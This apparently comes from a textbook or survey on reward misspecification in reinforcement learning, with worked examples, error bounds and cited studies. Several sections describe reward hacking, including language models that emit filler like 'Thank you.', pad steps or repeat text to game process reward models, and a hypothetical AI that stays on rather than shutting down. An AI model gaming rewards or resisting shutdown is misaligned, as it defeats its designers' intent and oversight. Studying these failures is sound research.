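The largest possible value error shrinks to zero as ε does, but the policy can change abruptly. Suppose a robot at a junction with γ = 0.99 can go left and earn 0.5 per step forever, or go right and earn 0.501. Going left is worth 50 and going right is worth 50.1. If a proxy adds 0.002 to each step on the left road, it raises the value of going left to 50.2. The best value at the junction changes by only 0.1, but the robot switches from always going right to always going left.

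When actions are exactly tied for best, an arbitrarily small reward error can change what the agent does. Xu proves this by taking two actions with equal Q-values, raising one of them by a small amount x, and using the Bellman equation to find the reward function that would produce the new Q-values. This reward function differs from the original by at most (1+γ)x, so it converges to the original as x goes to zero. But for every positive x, the favoured action is the only best one. The agent's behaviour still jumps if it chooses evenly among m tied actions, because the probability of the favoured one goes from 1/m to 1 as soon as x is positive.

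If every state has a single best action, both for the given reward and for all rewards close to it, the optimal policy varies continuously with the reward. With a finite set of actions, a small enough error in the reward then doesn't change the policy at all.

A sudden change in the policy doesn't necessarily cause a large loss. The robot that wrongly goes left at the junction loses 0.1 out of 50.1, because so small an error can only reverse a choice between nearly equal options. Xu is mainly concerned with language models, where the proxy gives equal reward to outputs that people value differently. For example, a reward based only on the correct final answer is the same for sound reasoning and for an invented justification that ends in that answer.

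The same thing can happen to a robot with two equally long routes to its charger, one of them across wet cement. If the true reward for stepping in the cement is −5 and the proxy leaves this out, an extra 0.001 somewhere on that route sends the robot through it. I would blame the resulting loss on the omission, which is a reward error of 5, and not on the 0.001. But the discontinuity does make the omission harder to find. A designer can test the robot, watch it take the clean route, make a trivial change to the reward and get the other route. (A bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation, smooths out the jump.)

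### How large an error must be to change an action

The action gap is the difference in Q* between the best and second-best actions in a state. If every Q-value is within η of its true value, the best action still has the highest value wherever the gap is more than 2η. A reward error of ε changes Q* by at most ε/(1−γ), so the optimal policy is guaranteed to stay the same if ε is below (1−γ)/2 times the smallest gap.

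This guarantee is often much stricter than necessary. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, the smallest gap is 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081, in cell 1, so the guarantee covers reward errors up to about 0.004. But the robot charges from every cell as long as ε is below about 0.064, whatever the pattern of errors.

The reason is that only the error in the difference between two actions matters. Compare a robot that walks to the charger now with one that bumps the wall once and then walks. Both take the same three steps and collect the same errors on them, one step apart. If E is the total error on the walk, then

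error in the difference = δ(bump) + 0.9E − E = δ(bump) − 0.1E

E is at most (1 + 0.9 + 0.81)ε = 2.71ε, so the error in the difference is at most 1.271ε. The general bound is 20ε. ε must be at least 0.081/1.271, or about 0.064, to close a gap of 0.081.

Checking a single bump also covers a robot that stays at the wall forever. If no single departure from the truly best policy, followed by an immediate return to it, has a higher value under the proxy, then the policy satisfies the proxy's Bellman optimality equation and is also the best policy under the proxy.

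The same cancellation happens in any environment where the effects of a choice wear off. Suppose the agent takes one of two actions and then follows the same policy either way. Once the two runs reach the same state, their later errors are equal and cancel. If the runs stay apart for T steps on average, the error in the difference between the two actions' values is at most 2εT, whatever the discount factor. With T = 10 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.2, whereas the general bound is 2 at γ = 0.99 and 20 at γ = 0.999. The important quantity here is the mixing time, the number of steps until an agent's position hardly depends on where it started.

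*Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that, if the best policy mixes, the highest and lowest optimal values differ by at most the order of its mixing time, even when the values themselves are of the order of 1/(1−γ). A similar limit holds if the agent can get from any state to any other within a certain expected number of steps. For example, when someone carries the robot back to cell 1 after each charge, all its states are worth about 250 at γ = 0.999, but the best and worst differ by only 0.75.

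That robot goes round a fixed circuit, so its position always depends on where it started. The errors still largely cancel, because a delay only shifts the same sequence of errors by one step. The table gives the largest reward error that cannot change the robot's behaviour, first for a single trip to the charger and then for endless trips. The errors may be positive or negative and occur at every step, including the step back to cell 1.

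| γ | Single trip, general guarantee | Single trip, actual limit | Repeated trips, general guarantee | Repeated trips, actual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.012 | 0.118 |
| 0.99 | 0.00005 | 0.0095 | 0.0012 | 0.124 |
| 0.999 | 0.0000005 | 0.0010 | 0.00012 | 0.125 |

For repeated trips, the actual limit on ε approaches 0.125 as the horizon grows. Bumping the wall once delays every later charge by a step, which lowers the return by a quarter of a unit on average, and the error in the difference between the two actions' values is at most 2ε. For a single trip, the errors cancel just as well, but the difference shrinks as the horizon grows. A far-sighted robot that will charge only once loses almost nothing by waiting a step, so a tiny reward for waiting is enough to stop it, and will stop it again at the next step.

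This helps little or not at all in two kinds of environment. In the first, paths never meet again after they split, like the roads from the junction, so errors on one can't cancel errors on the other. In the second, the gap between rewards is so small that errors in the proxy can obscure it. Fast mixing doesn't lower the worst-case regret there. The one-state example with rewards of 0 and 0.02 mixes immediately, but the agent still loses 0.02 at every step.

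### Small gaps and weak influence

The effect of value errors therefore depends heavily on how common small gaps are. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* studies problems with two actions in which the share of states with a gap between 0 and t is at most c × t^ζ, for some constants c and ζ. A large ζ means that near-ties are rare. A greedy agent can choose wrongly only where the gap is at most 2η, and a wrong choice there loses at most 2η in value, before counting later mistakes. Multiplying this loss by the share of such states gives a bound proportional to η^(1+ζ). With ζ = 1, halving the value error cuts the bound to a quarter.

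Farahmand illustrates this with value iteration on a chain of 500 states, with a correct reward and γ = 0.95. The value error shrank roughly as 0.95^k over k sweeps, and the regret roughly as 0.95^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 sweeps reduce the value error to about 8% of its initial size and the regret to about 1%.

The theorem weights states by how often the truly best policy visits them. Its bound includes a factor that grows when other policies visit some states much more often, and that becomes infinite if they can reach states the best policy never visits. This matters for reward errors in particular because a faulty reward can draw the agent into states the best policy rarely or never visits, where near-ties between actions may be everywhere.

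Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, look for features of the environment that limit a different kind of mistake. Their agent has the correct reward and transitions but plans with a discount factor γ that is smaller than the task's own, γ′. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate one of their bounds, which in slightly different notation is

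loss ≤ κ × (γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ′) × u/(1 − γ′(1 − u))

Here κ is the largest difference in optimal value between any two states at the smaller discount factor, and u is the largest share of next-state probability that a change of action can shift. The size of the values doesn't appear in the bound, because adding the same amount to every state's value changes no decision. If actions have no influence on later states, u is zero and so is the loss. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system that can safely ignore the future because its suggestions don't affect the outcome of later ones. They also tighten the bound by calculating u only over the states where the two policies choose different actions.

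The argument behind u carries over to reward errors that depend only on the state. After t steps, the positions of an agent under any two policies still overlap by at least (1−u)^t, and errors in the overlapping part cancel. The regret is then at most

2ε × [1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−u))]

For ε = 0.01 and u = 0.01, this gives 0.017 at γ = 0.9, compared with 0.2 from the general bound. It gives 0.99 instead of 2 at γ = 0.99, and 18 instead of 20 at γ = 0.999. Weak influence protects well over horizons much shorter than 1/u steps. Over longer horizons, many small shifts add up to a completely different future, unless the environment also mixes.

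### Bad values in the right order

An agent can choose well even when its values are wrong by much more than the gap between the actions' true values. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) begins with a choice between two actions that have no later consequences. The true rewards are 20 and 18. The learner's model wrongly assumes that the first reward is three times the second, so it fits a single number θ and predicts 3θ and θ. If all its data come from the second action, it sets θ = 18 and predicts 54 and 18. The first prediction is off by 34 and the gap is only 2, but the learner still takes the better action. The same happens with any mixture of data from the two actions, because θ is always positive and 3θ is therefore larger than θ.

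For problems with this property, Banerjee and Gopalan prove that two standard learning algorithms have a total loss that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. In worst-case results for wrong models, the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The better result depends on the ranking of actions built into the model being correct. If the true rewards were 18 and 20, the same learner would always prefer the first action and lose 2 each time it chose it.

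The result extends to tasks with several stages, where the agent learns the last stage first and works backwards. It holds if, whenever the estimates for one stage rank the best action first in every state, the fitted estimates for the stage before it do too. This condition is much harder to satisfy than it sounds, because the agent adds the estimated value of the next state to the immediate reward, so the size of the estimates matters as well as their order.

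Putting numbers into their two-stage example shows the difficulty. The first action earns 1 and leads to a state where the agent can earn 5 or 4. The second earns nothing and leads to a state where it can earn 10 or 9. The second action is better, by 10 to 6. Suppose the fitted model shrinks each later reward's distance from their average of 7 to a tenth of its true size. It estimates the rewards at 6.8 and 6.7 in one state and 7.3 and 7.2 in the other, which keeps all four in the right order. But the first action looks worth 1 + 6.8 = 7.8 and the second only 7.3. The agent takes the first action and loses 4, even though it would make the right choice in either of the later states.

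## Reward errors that the agent can collect repeatedly

In the two-stage example, the agent makes one wrong choice, loses 4, and the task ends. When a task continues, the agent can often return to a state where the reward is too high and collect the same error again.

Suppose the faulty wall sensor in the corridor registers 0.12 on the first bump only and works properly afterwards. At γ = 0.9, a robot in cell 1 bumps the wall once and then walks to the charger, because 0.12 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.849 is slightly more than 0.81. The bump delays it by one step, so the regret is 0.081. A robot in cell 2 goes straight to the charger, because that has a proxy value of 0.9, while going back for a single 0.12 has a proxy value of 0.76. When the sensor registered the same 0.12 error on every bump, the regrets were 0.81 from cell 1 and 0.9 from cell 2.

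An agent that can collect an error δ once every k steps, forever, accumulates

δ(1 + γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + …) = δ/(1 − γᵏ)

The table gives the factor by which such a loop multiplies a single error.

| Steps between visits | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 100 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The same formula applies to the true reward. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and takes 100 steps each time, while the agent can collect a small error at every step. At γ = 0.99, repetition multiplies the error by 100 and the goal's reward by only 1.6, so an error of 0.016 per step is worth as much as repeatedly reaching the goal. The relevant comparison is between the error and the goal's reward per step, and a designer who compares the error with the full reward of 1 will probably dismiss it.

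### The bicycle and the boat

Klassen's calculation about the bicycle that rolls forward and back simplifies a real case. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent earned a reward for moving closer to the goal, and it learned to ride in circles without ever arriving. It earned a reward on every lap because part of each lap brought the bicycle closer to the goal.

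OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It abandoned the race, caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

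Potential-based shaping would have repaired the bicycle's reward, because a full circle would then earn nothing.

The boat is a harder case. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the reward for targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based. But on OpenAI's account, the targets were the game's own score, and the game did not directly reward progress. Turning the points into potential differences would cancel them on every route and leave the agent no reason to prefer one route to another. The designer would first have to add a reward for finishing. The potential could then be the number of targets currently down. The agent would gain a point for each hit and lose it when the target reappeared, so circling in the lagoon would add nothing.

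### A trap on the way to the goal

Both rewards look like mistakes in hindsight, but Marklund and colleagues construct an example in which a much less obvious fault has the same effect. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) illustrate the difference with chess, where a player cares about protecting the queen only as far as it helps to win.

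The example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". M is a large number and p is a small probability.

| State | True reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability p, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

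The best policy is to always move. The agent then waits in the common state for 1/p steps on average, spends one step at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal, and starts again. The worst policy is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, which gives an average reward of −1 per step.

Now let M = 20, and let the proxy give 1 at the instrumental goal instead of −1. It is correct everywhere else, so ε = 2.

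| | p = 1/15 | p = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a round trip, in steps | 17 | 102 |
| Proxy reward per step for round trips | 21/17 = 1.24 | 21/102 = 0.21 |
| Proxy reward per step for staying at the instrumental goal | 1 | 1 |
| True reward per step for round trips | 19/17 = 1.12 | 19/102 = 0.19 |
| True reward per step under the policy that is best for the proxy | 1.12 | −1 |

The error does no harm at p = 1/15, but at p = 1/100 the agent stops at the instrumental goal forever and does as badly as possible. The agent's behavior changes at p = 1/19, where both policies earn the same under the proxy.

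The terminal goal still offers 20 times as much proxy reward as the instrumental goal. But an agent that goes there must then wait about a hundred steps in the common state, when it could have been collecting a hundred rewards of 1 at the instrumental goal.

The same error would be harmless in the other two states. At the terminal goal, an extra 2 only makes round trips more attractive. At the common state, the error would have to exceed 9.5 before the agent stayed there, because an agent that makes round trips already spends 98% of its time in the common state and collects most of the error anyway. At the instrumental goal, an error of 1.2 is enough. In general, staying in a state s beats the truly best policy under the proxy if

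δ × (1 − the best policy's share of time in s) > best average true reward − r(s)

For the instrumental goal at p = 1/100, the right-hand side is 0.19 + 1 = 1.19 and the share of time is about 1%, which gives the threshold of 1.2.

Marklund and colleagues work with average reward, but adding a discount factor shows the effect of the horizon. Suppose p = 1/100 and the agent has just reached the instrumental goal. At γ = 0.95, staying has a proxy value of 20 and making round trips has 23.4, so the agent goes on to the terminal goal. At γ = 0.96, the values are 25 and 24.6, so it stays. Lengthening the effective horizon from 20 steps to 25 therefore switches the agent from the best policy to the worst, even though round trips have the highest true value at both discount factors.

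### How much conflation is enough

A designer could arrive at such a proxy by confusing reward with value. Visiting the instrumental goal gives a reward of −1, but the state has high value because the terminal goal is one step away. With M = 20 and p = 1/100, the relative value of the instrumental goal is 18.6 higher than that of the common state, and the relative value of the terminal goal is 19.8 higher.

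Marklund and colleagues define conflation as a proxy that lies part of the way from the true reward to the relative value function V\*. There must be a number β, above 0 and at most 1, such that

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V\*

for some positive c and some k. These two constants allow for rescaling the proxy and adding a fixed amount to it everywhere, neither of which affects which policy has the highest average. They call β the degree of conflation. (The definition excludes cases where V\* is itself only a rescaled and shifted version of r.)

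A mixture of 90% reward and 10% relative value gives the following, if we count relative value from the common state.

| State | True reward | Relative value | Proxy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

This is nearly the same as the proxy in the last example. The mixture barely changes the reward for the terminal goal, but it changes the reward at the instrumental goal from negative to positive.

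Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers any proxy whose degree of conflation is at least some fixed β\* > 0 for all M and p. If M is large enough and p small enough, every policy that is best under the proxy earns an average true reward of −1. Their appendix proves this for p below β\*/3 and M above 9/β\*².

These conditions are sufficient but far from necessary. For β\* = 0.1 they require M to be above 900, whereas M = 20 was already enough in the example. Solving the example directly shows that, for large M and small p, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds roughly

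1/M + p

This threshold is 0.06 for M = 20 and p = 1/100. For M = 1,000 and p = 1/1,000 it is 0.002, so a proxy that is 99.8% true reward is right at the threshold. The first term reflects the loss from staying at the instrumental goal, which the error has to outweigh, and the second reflects how often the terminal goal gives reward.

A triangle can also illustrate this. Each corner stands for spending all the time in one of the three states, with the terminal goal at the top. Each policy is a point whose position shows how the policy divides its time among the states. The policies available to the agent fill only a thin triangle along the bottom edge. Its two lower corners are staying in the common state and staying at the instrumental goal. Its third corner, for round trips, is less than 1% of the way to the top when p = 1/100.

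A reward function corresponds to a direction in this picture, and the best policy is the corner of the sliver that lies farthest in that direction. The true reward points almost straight up, so the best policy is to make round trips. But the upper edge of the sliver is nearly flat, so tilting the reward slightly towards the instrumental goal makes the instrumental goal's corner the farthest. An agent that gives up round trips for the instrumental goal loses about 1% of its time at the terminal goal and gains 99% at the instrumental goal. A unit of proxy reward at the instrumental goal therefore counts 101 times as much as a unit at the terminal goal.

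An error of 2 is only a tenth of the reward at the terminal goal, but it is more than ten times the 0.19 per step that the best policy earns. The regret is 1.19 per step, well within the general limit of 2ε = 4, so the example is consistent with the earlier bounds. A proxy's error can therefore be small in every state relative to the largest reward, yet large relative to the most the agent can earn per step on average.

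### Where the conditions hold

Marklund and colleagues draw two conditions from the example. First, some states offer high reward but the agent can't visit them often. Second, some high-value states yield rewards well below average, and the agent can visit them often. The instrumental goal satisfies the second condition because the agent can stay there.

They prove Theorem 1 only for the three-state example and leave a general theorem to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. But weaker conditions also produce the failure in the example.

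The example closest to a field observation comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to fetch a key and the game ends when the player finishes the level. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and others, an agent with a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Both conditions hold, because the agent can finish the level only once but can stay on the ladder indefinitely. A video of the run shows a high proxy reward as the agent moves up the ladder, which fits the explanation, but this is only one game and nobody measured β.

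Two further cases are hypothetical. In the first, an AI therapist treats people who compulsively wash their hands or check locks. Human therapists ask such patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. If the proxy rewards each short success, the AI may keep asking for one minute at a time, because a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward. In the second, people want an AI system to shut down, and the proxy rewards steps towards shutting down. The system may then stay on to keep taking those steps. Marklund and colleagues distinguish this from the usual worry about shutdown, in which a system stays on because that helps it reach some other goal.

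A designer who spotted the fault could fix the three-state proxy the same way as the bicycle reward. The proxy would add 2 when the agent arrives at the instrumental goal, nothing while it stays, and −2 when it leaves, so the bonus and deduction cancel over time. In this example, the arrival bonus would be safe even without the deduction, because the agent can't return without first going through the terminal goal and the long wait.

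### Scores for each step of reasoning

Language models that solve mathematics problems usually reason in written steps. The simplest training reward checks only the final answer, so the model gets no information about which steps were good. A process reward model is a second network that scores each step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the scores favour steps that merely look plausible, a language model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

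The language model can never revisit a state, because the state includes everything it has written so far. But a process reward model tends to misjudge similar steps in similar ways, so the language model can keep producing the same kind of overrated step until it reaches the length limit.

Standard reinforcement learning adds up the scores that a process reward model gives to each step, as it adds up any rewards. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that this is the main reason why process reward models lead to reward hacking. In their nine-step training example, the first three steps discuss how to approach the problem, and the other six carry out the solution with several mistakes. The process reward model correctly gave the mistakes negative scores. But when the scores were added up from each step to the end, the totals were positive for all three planning steps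 (+2.54 for the first) and negative for all six solution steps. Training on these totals makes planning more likely and solving less likely, and the model learned to write plans without ever carrying them out.

Their alternative is to value a response by its lowest-scoring step. People who use process reward models to pick the best of many finished answers often do this already. To put it into practice, Cheng and colleagues multiply each step's score rᵢ by a weight

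exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then add up the results as usual. When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step. Every step up to the worst one then receives that step's score as its return, and later steps receive zero. Even at T = 1, which gives a much looser approximation, the total for the example changes from +2.54 to −0.14.

The earlier bounds explain why using the lowest step score instead of the sum should help. If every score is within ε of the correct one, the lowest score is also within ε of the correct lowest score, however many steps there are, while the sum can be wrong by as much as ε times the number of steps.

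Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a set of reasoning steps that people had marked for correctness. They then used the reward model to train three language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The main comparison used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5% on five benchmarks before this training.

- With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the average had fallen to about 30%.
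- With the lowest score, the average rose to 49.3%.
- With a reward for correct final answers and no step scores, it rose to 48.3%.
- With the lowest score, plus a check of the final answer on a tenth of the problems, it rose to 53.3%.

Runs that used the lowest score also took about 30% as many training steps as the run that checked final answers to reach the same accuracy.

The collapse under summed scores is large, but the ranking of the other three methods is less certain. Almost all of the combined method's lead comes from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems, on which it scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, all three methods average between 45.3% and 46%. The figures also come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show any later decline. Summing makes the rewards much larger as well as easier to exploit, so oversized updates may have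 caused part of the collapse. Cheng and colleagues doubled the step scores in another run that used the lowest score, and that run also collapsed.

Using the lowest step score as the return delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. In the run with step scores alone, the share of correct answers began to fall sharply at training step 270 while the step scores kept rising. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. A process reward model of this type scores each step from the text before it, so the score does not reflect whether anything follows. A polite line with no mistake in it gets a high score, and if it is the only line, its score is also the lowest, so the whole response gets a high return.

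### Other ways of combining the scores

Each way of combining step scores favours a different kind of bad answer. The table uses made-up scores between 0 and 1 for three responses. The last column sums the logarithms of the scores, which is how *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the process reward.

| Response | Sum | Average | Lowest | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sound steps, each scored 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 | −0.53 |
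| The same, but with one wrong step scored 0.1 and 20 steps of padding scored 0.95 | 22.7 | 0.91 | 0.1 | −3.75 |
| One irrelevant line scored 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

Summing the scores strongly rewards padding. Averaging them rewards it slightly, because enough harmless steps dilute the wrong one. Taking the lowest score or summing the logarithms penalises the wrong step, but both methods rank the irrelevant line above the sound solution. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so every extra step with a probability below 1 lowers the sum of logarithms, and the model can raise that sum by writing less.

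Both kinds of failure occur in practice. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when the average step score made up 40% of the reward, models split simple operations into many tiny steps to raise the proportion of correct ones. With another version of the reward, which divided the number of correct steps by the total, models put the whole solution into a single step and scored one out of one. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites several other studies that found the same two patterns, with no improvement in answer accuracy.

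The problem also occurs outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that is rewarded for writing critiques that match the points human critics made. When the reward measured only how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote too many critiques. A more balanced measure worked for longer, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then added an instruction to check for repeated arguments before scoring.

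Such patches can fail. Cheng and colleagues found that the collapse after doubling the step scores began with long, repetitive responses whose final answers the checker accepted as correct. The first of these appeared at training step 361, and training collapsed by step 365. They tried using text matching to detect repetitive responses and give them no reward, but this made little difference because the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which text matching didn't detect.

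A more general approach is to make the step scores depend on the final outcome. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) compared a method that does this with two other ways of scoring steps. Under the other two, the reward rose quickly while the text became repetitive and accuracy fell. Training remained stable when the scores were closely tied to the outcome, because repeating a step that doesn't help reach the answer no longer earns extra reward.

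## Why planning seeks out the errors

An agent can collect the same reward error many times by repeating a loop. Even without a loop, an agent that compares many plans can choose a bad one, because the plan that looks best is usually one with large errors that make it look better than it is.

### Evaluating one policy and choosing among many

Optimisation leaves the reward errors as they are but changes the occupancy, which determines how much each error counts towards the value.

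Suppose that at the start of each run a robot enters one of two halls and stays there. The main hall has a true reward of 0.5 per step, and the proxy is correct there. The annexe has a true reward of 0, but the proxy gives 0.6. The designer tests the proxy on data from a policy that chose the main hall in 99 runs out of 100. At γ = 0.99:

| Policy | Average reward error | Proxy value | True value |
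|---|---|---|---|
| The one that produced the data | 0.006 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| The best one under the proxy | 0.6 | 60 | 0 |

On the data, the proxy overstates the value by about 1%. Optimising the proxy then leads the robot to spend all its time in the annexe, so the average error becomes a hundred times larger and the true value falls to zero.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use an inequality that limits this effect. They apply it to a language model's responses, but it holds for occupancies too:

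average |δ| under the new policy ≤ √(C × average δ² on the data)

C measures how far the new policy has moved from the data. It is the ratio of the new policy's occupancy to the data's, averaged over the places the new policy visits. For the robot, C is 1/0.01 = 100 and the average of δ² is 0.01 × 0.36 = 0.0036, so the limit is 0.6, which the robot reaches exactly.

Long horizons can make such ratios enormous. If a new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each of 100 actions in a row, it is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely to produce that exact path. (Occupancy ratios grow more slowly where different paths lead to the same states.)

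A reward model's good average score on test data is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on an optimised policy's behaviour. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robot policies trained with a visual reward model, reports that evaluation can hide the model's errors on the subset of behaviour that optimisation amplifies.

Overestimates and underestimates also have different effects. If the proxy gave −0.6 in the annexe, the robot would stay in the main hall, where its value estimate is exact. If the reward error is equally likely to be +0.6 or −0.6, it is zero on average, but the robot overestimates its own value by 60 in the first case and by 0 in the second, an average of 30.

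### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler described this effect in business decisions in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse. When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. This happens because a high estimate is partly a sign of a favourable error.

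For example, suppose three options are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average. With ten options, this average rises to 1.54, and with a hundred, to 2.51. For large n, the average for n options approaches √(2 ln n), which grows very slowly.

Slow growth sounds reassuring, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the horizon.

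### Choosing among branching paths

Suppose an agent has b actions at each step and every action leads to a new state, so there are bᴴ different paths of H steps. All true rewards are zero, and there is no discounting. Each action's reward error is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

On a path chosen in advance, the total error has a standard deviation of σ√H. The best-looking path is the highest of bᴴ such totals, so its total is about

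σ√H × √(2 ln bᴴ) = σ√H × √(2H ln b) = σH√(2 ln b)

With b = 2, σ = 0.1 and H = 100, the typical error on a fixed path is 1, while the best-looking path has an average error of about 11.2. Treating the paths as independent gives a slightly higher estimate, about 11.8, because it ignores the early steps that paths in a tree share, which make their errors differ less.

The table compares three ways of choosing a path for b = 2 and σ = 0.1. The agent in the third column looks only one step ahead and always takes the action with the higher proxy reward.

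| Steps | Typical error, path fixed in advance | Average error, one step ahead | Upper limit on average error, best of all paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 56 | 118 |

When a planner chooses the path with the highest proxy reward, random errors no longer cancel out, and their total again grows in proportion to the horizon, as in the worst case. In the earlier example, each step has a random error of +0.02 or −0.02, and the errors typically add up to about 0.2 in size over 100 steps of a fixed path. In a tree with two actions per step, the path with the highest proxy reward typically has a negative error at only about two of its 100 steps, so its errors total about 1.9 out of a possible 2.

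If all the paths are truly worth 0, the overestimate causes no regret. It does cause regret if one path in the tree with σ = 0.1 ends with a reward of 5. That reward is five times the typical error on a path, so an agent choosing between this path and one other would almost certainly choose correctly. But the agent is choosing among all the paths, and the best-looking of the others has a proxy total of about 11, while this path has about 5, give or take 1. The agent therefore takes the other path and loses 5 in true reward.

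Suppose the true rewards also vary, as independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.1. Half the variance in the proxy reward then comes from the true reward, so the true total of any chosen path is on average half its proxy total. By the same formula, the path with the highest proxy total has a proxy total of about 16.7 and a true total of 8.3, while the truly best path has a true total of 11.8. The agent loses about 29% of the best possible total but still does far better than a random path, which averages 0. Independent Gaussian errors of equal size thus reduce the benefit of search but never make it worse than no search. Search can do worse only if the errors are larger in some places than in others, or fall mainly on bad options.

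### When paths merge

The calculation assumes that every path keeps adding new, independent errors. In most environments, different paths lead back to the same states, and the effect depends on how they do so.

If all actions lead to the same next state, looking further ahead gains nothing, and the best total over 100 steps is 5.6, the same as for an agent that looks one step ahead. If only some paths merge, the total lies between 5.6 and 11.8, as long as the errors at each step are new. Merging lowers the total, but the total still grows in proportion to the horizon.

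The total can be larger than in the tree if the agent can return to a state and collect the same error again. Suppose there are only 100 states, each with one fixed error, and the agent can stay in any of them. The largest of the 100 errors averages 0.25, so an agent that stays in that state for 100 steps accumulates an average total error of 25.

A learned reward model tends to make similar errors on neighbouring paths, so the planner has fewer paths with independent errors to choose from. But the errors along a single path also tend to be similar, so they cancel less.

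Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use an independence assumption to reach a much stronger conclusion. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and pursues whichever attainable outcomes have the highest proxy reward. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent, and optimising an unrelated reward would usually give a result close to worthless. They prove that the true reward can stay above a safety threshold only if the proxy contains at least

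(1/p) × D

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the chance that the agent can bring about a given outcome, for the outcome where this chance is highest. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If the threshold is 0.5 and an unrelated objective earns about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a billion, the proxy would need 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is not out of reach. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind. In their example of a coding agent, specifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes.

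Real reward models generalise from one outcome to similar ones, but the theorem assumes that they don't. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same true reward, and argue that the requirement stays just as large. Their argument assumes that either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are. If each outcome were attainable independently, a large group would nearly always contain an attainable one, so p would be close to 1 and the requirement would nearly disappear.

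In the same model, random behaviour is safe because an agent needs skill to reach the extreme outcomes. However little information the designer can supply, there is some proxy that, when optimised to a limited degree, gives better results than no optimisation.

### More capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a faulty reward. They built nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the video game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained agents whose networks varied in number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude. In some tasks they also varied the training time, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations.

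With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and with four of those it fell suddenly at a certain network size. One of the four was the traffic proxy that rewards average speed instead of short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge a car from a ramp onto a highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic flowing freely but left the car's passengers stuck.

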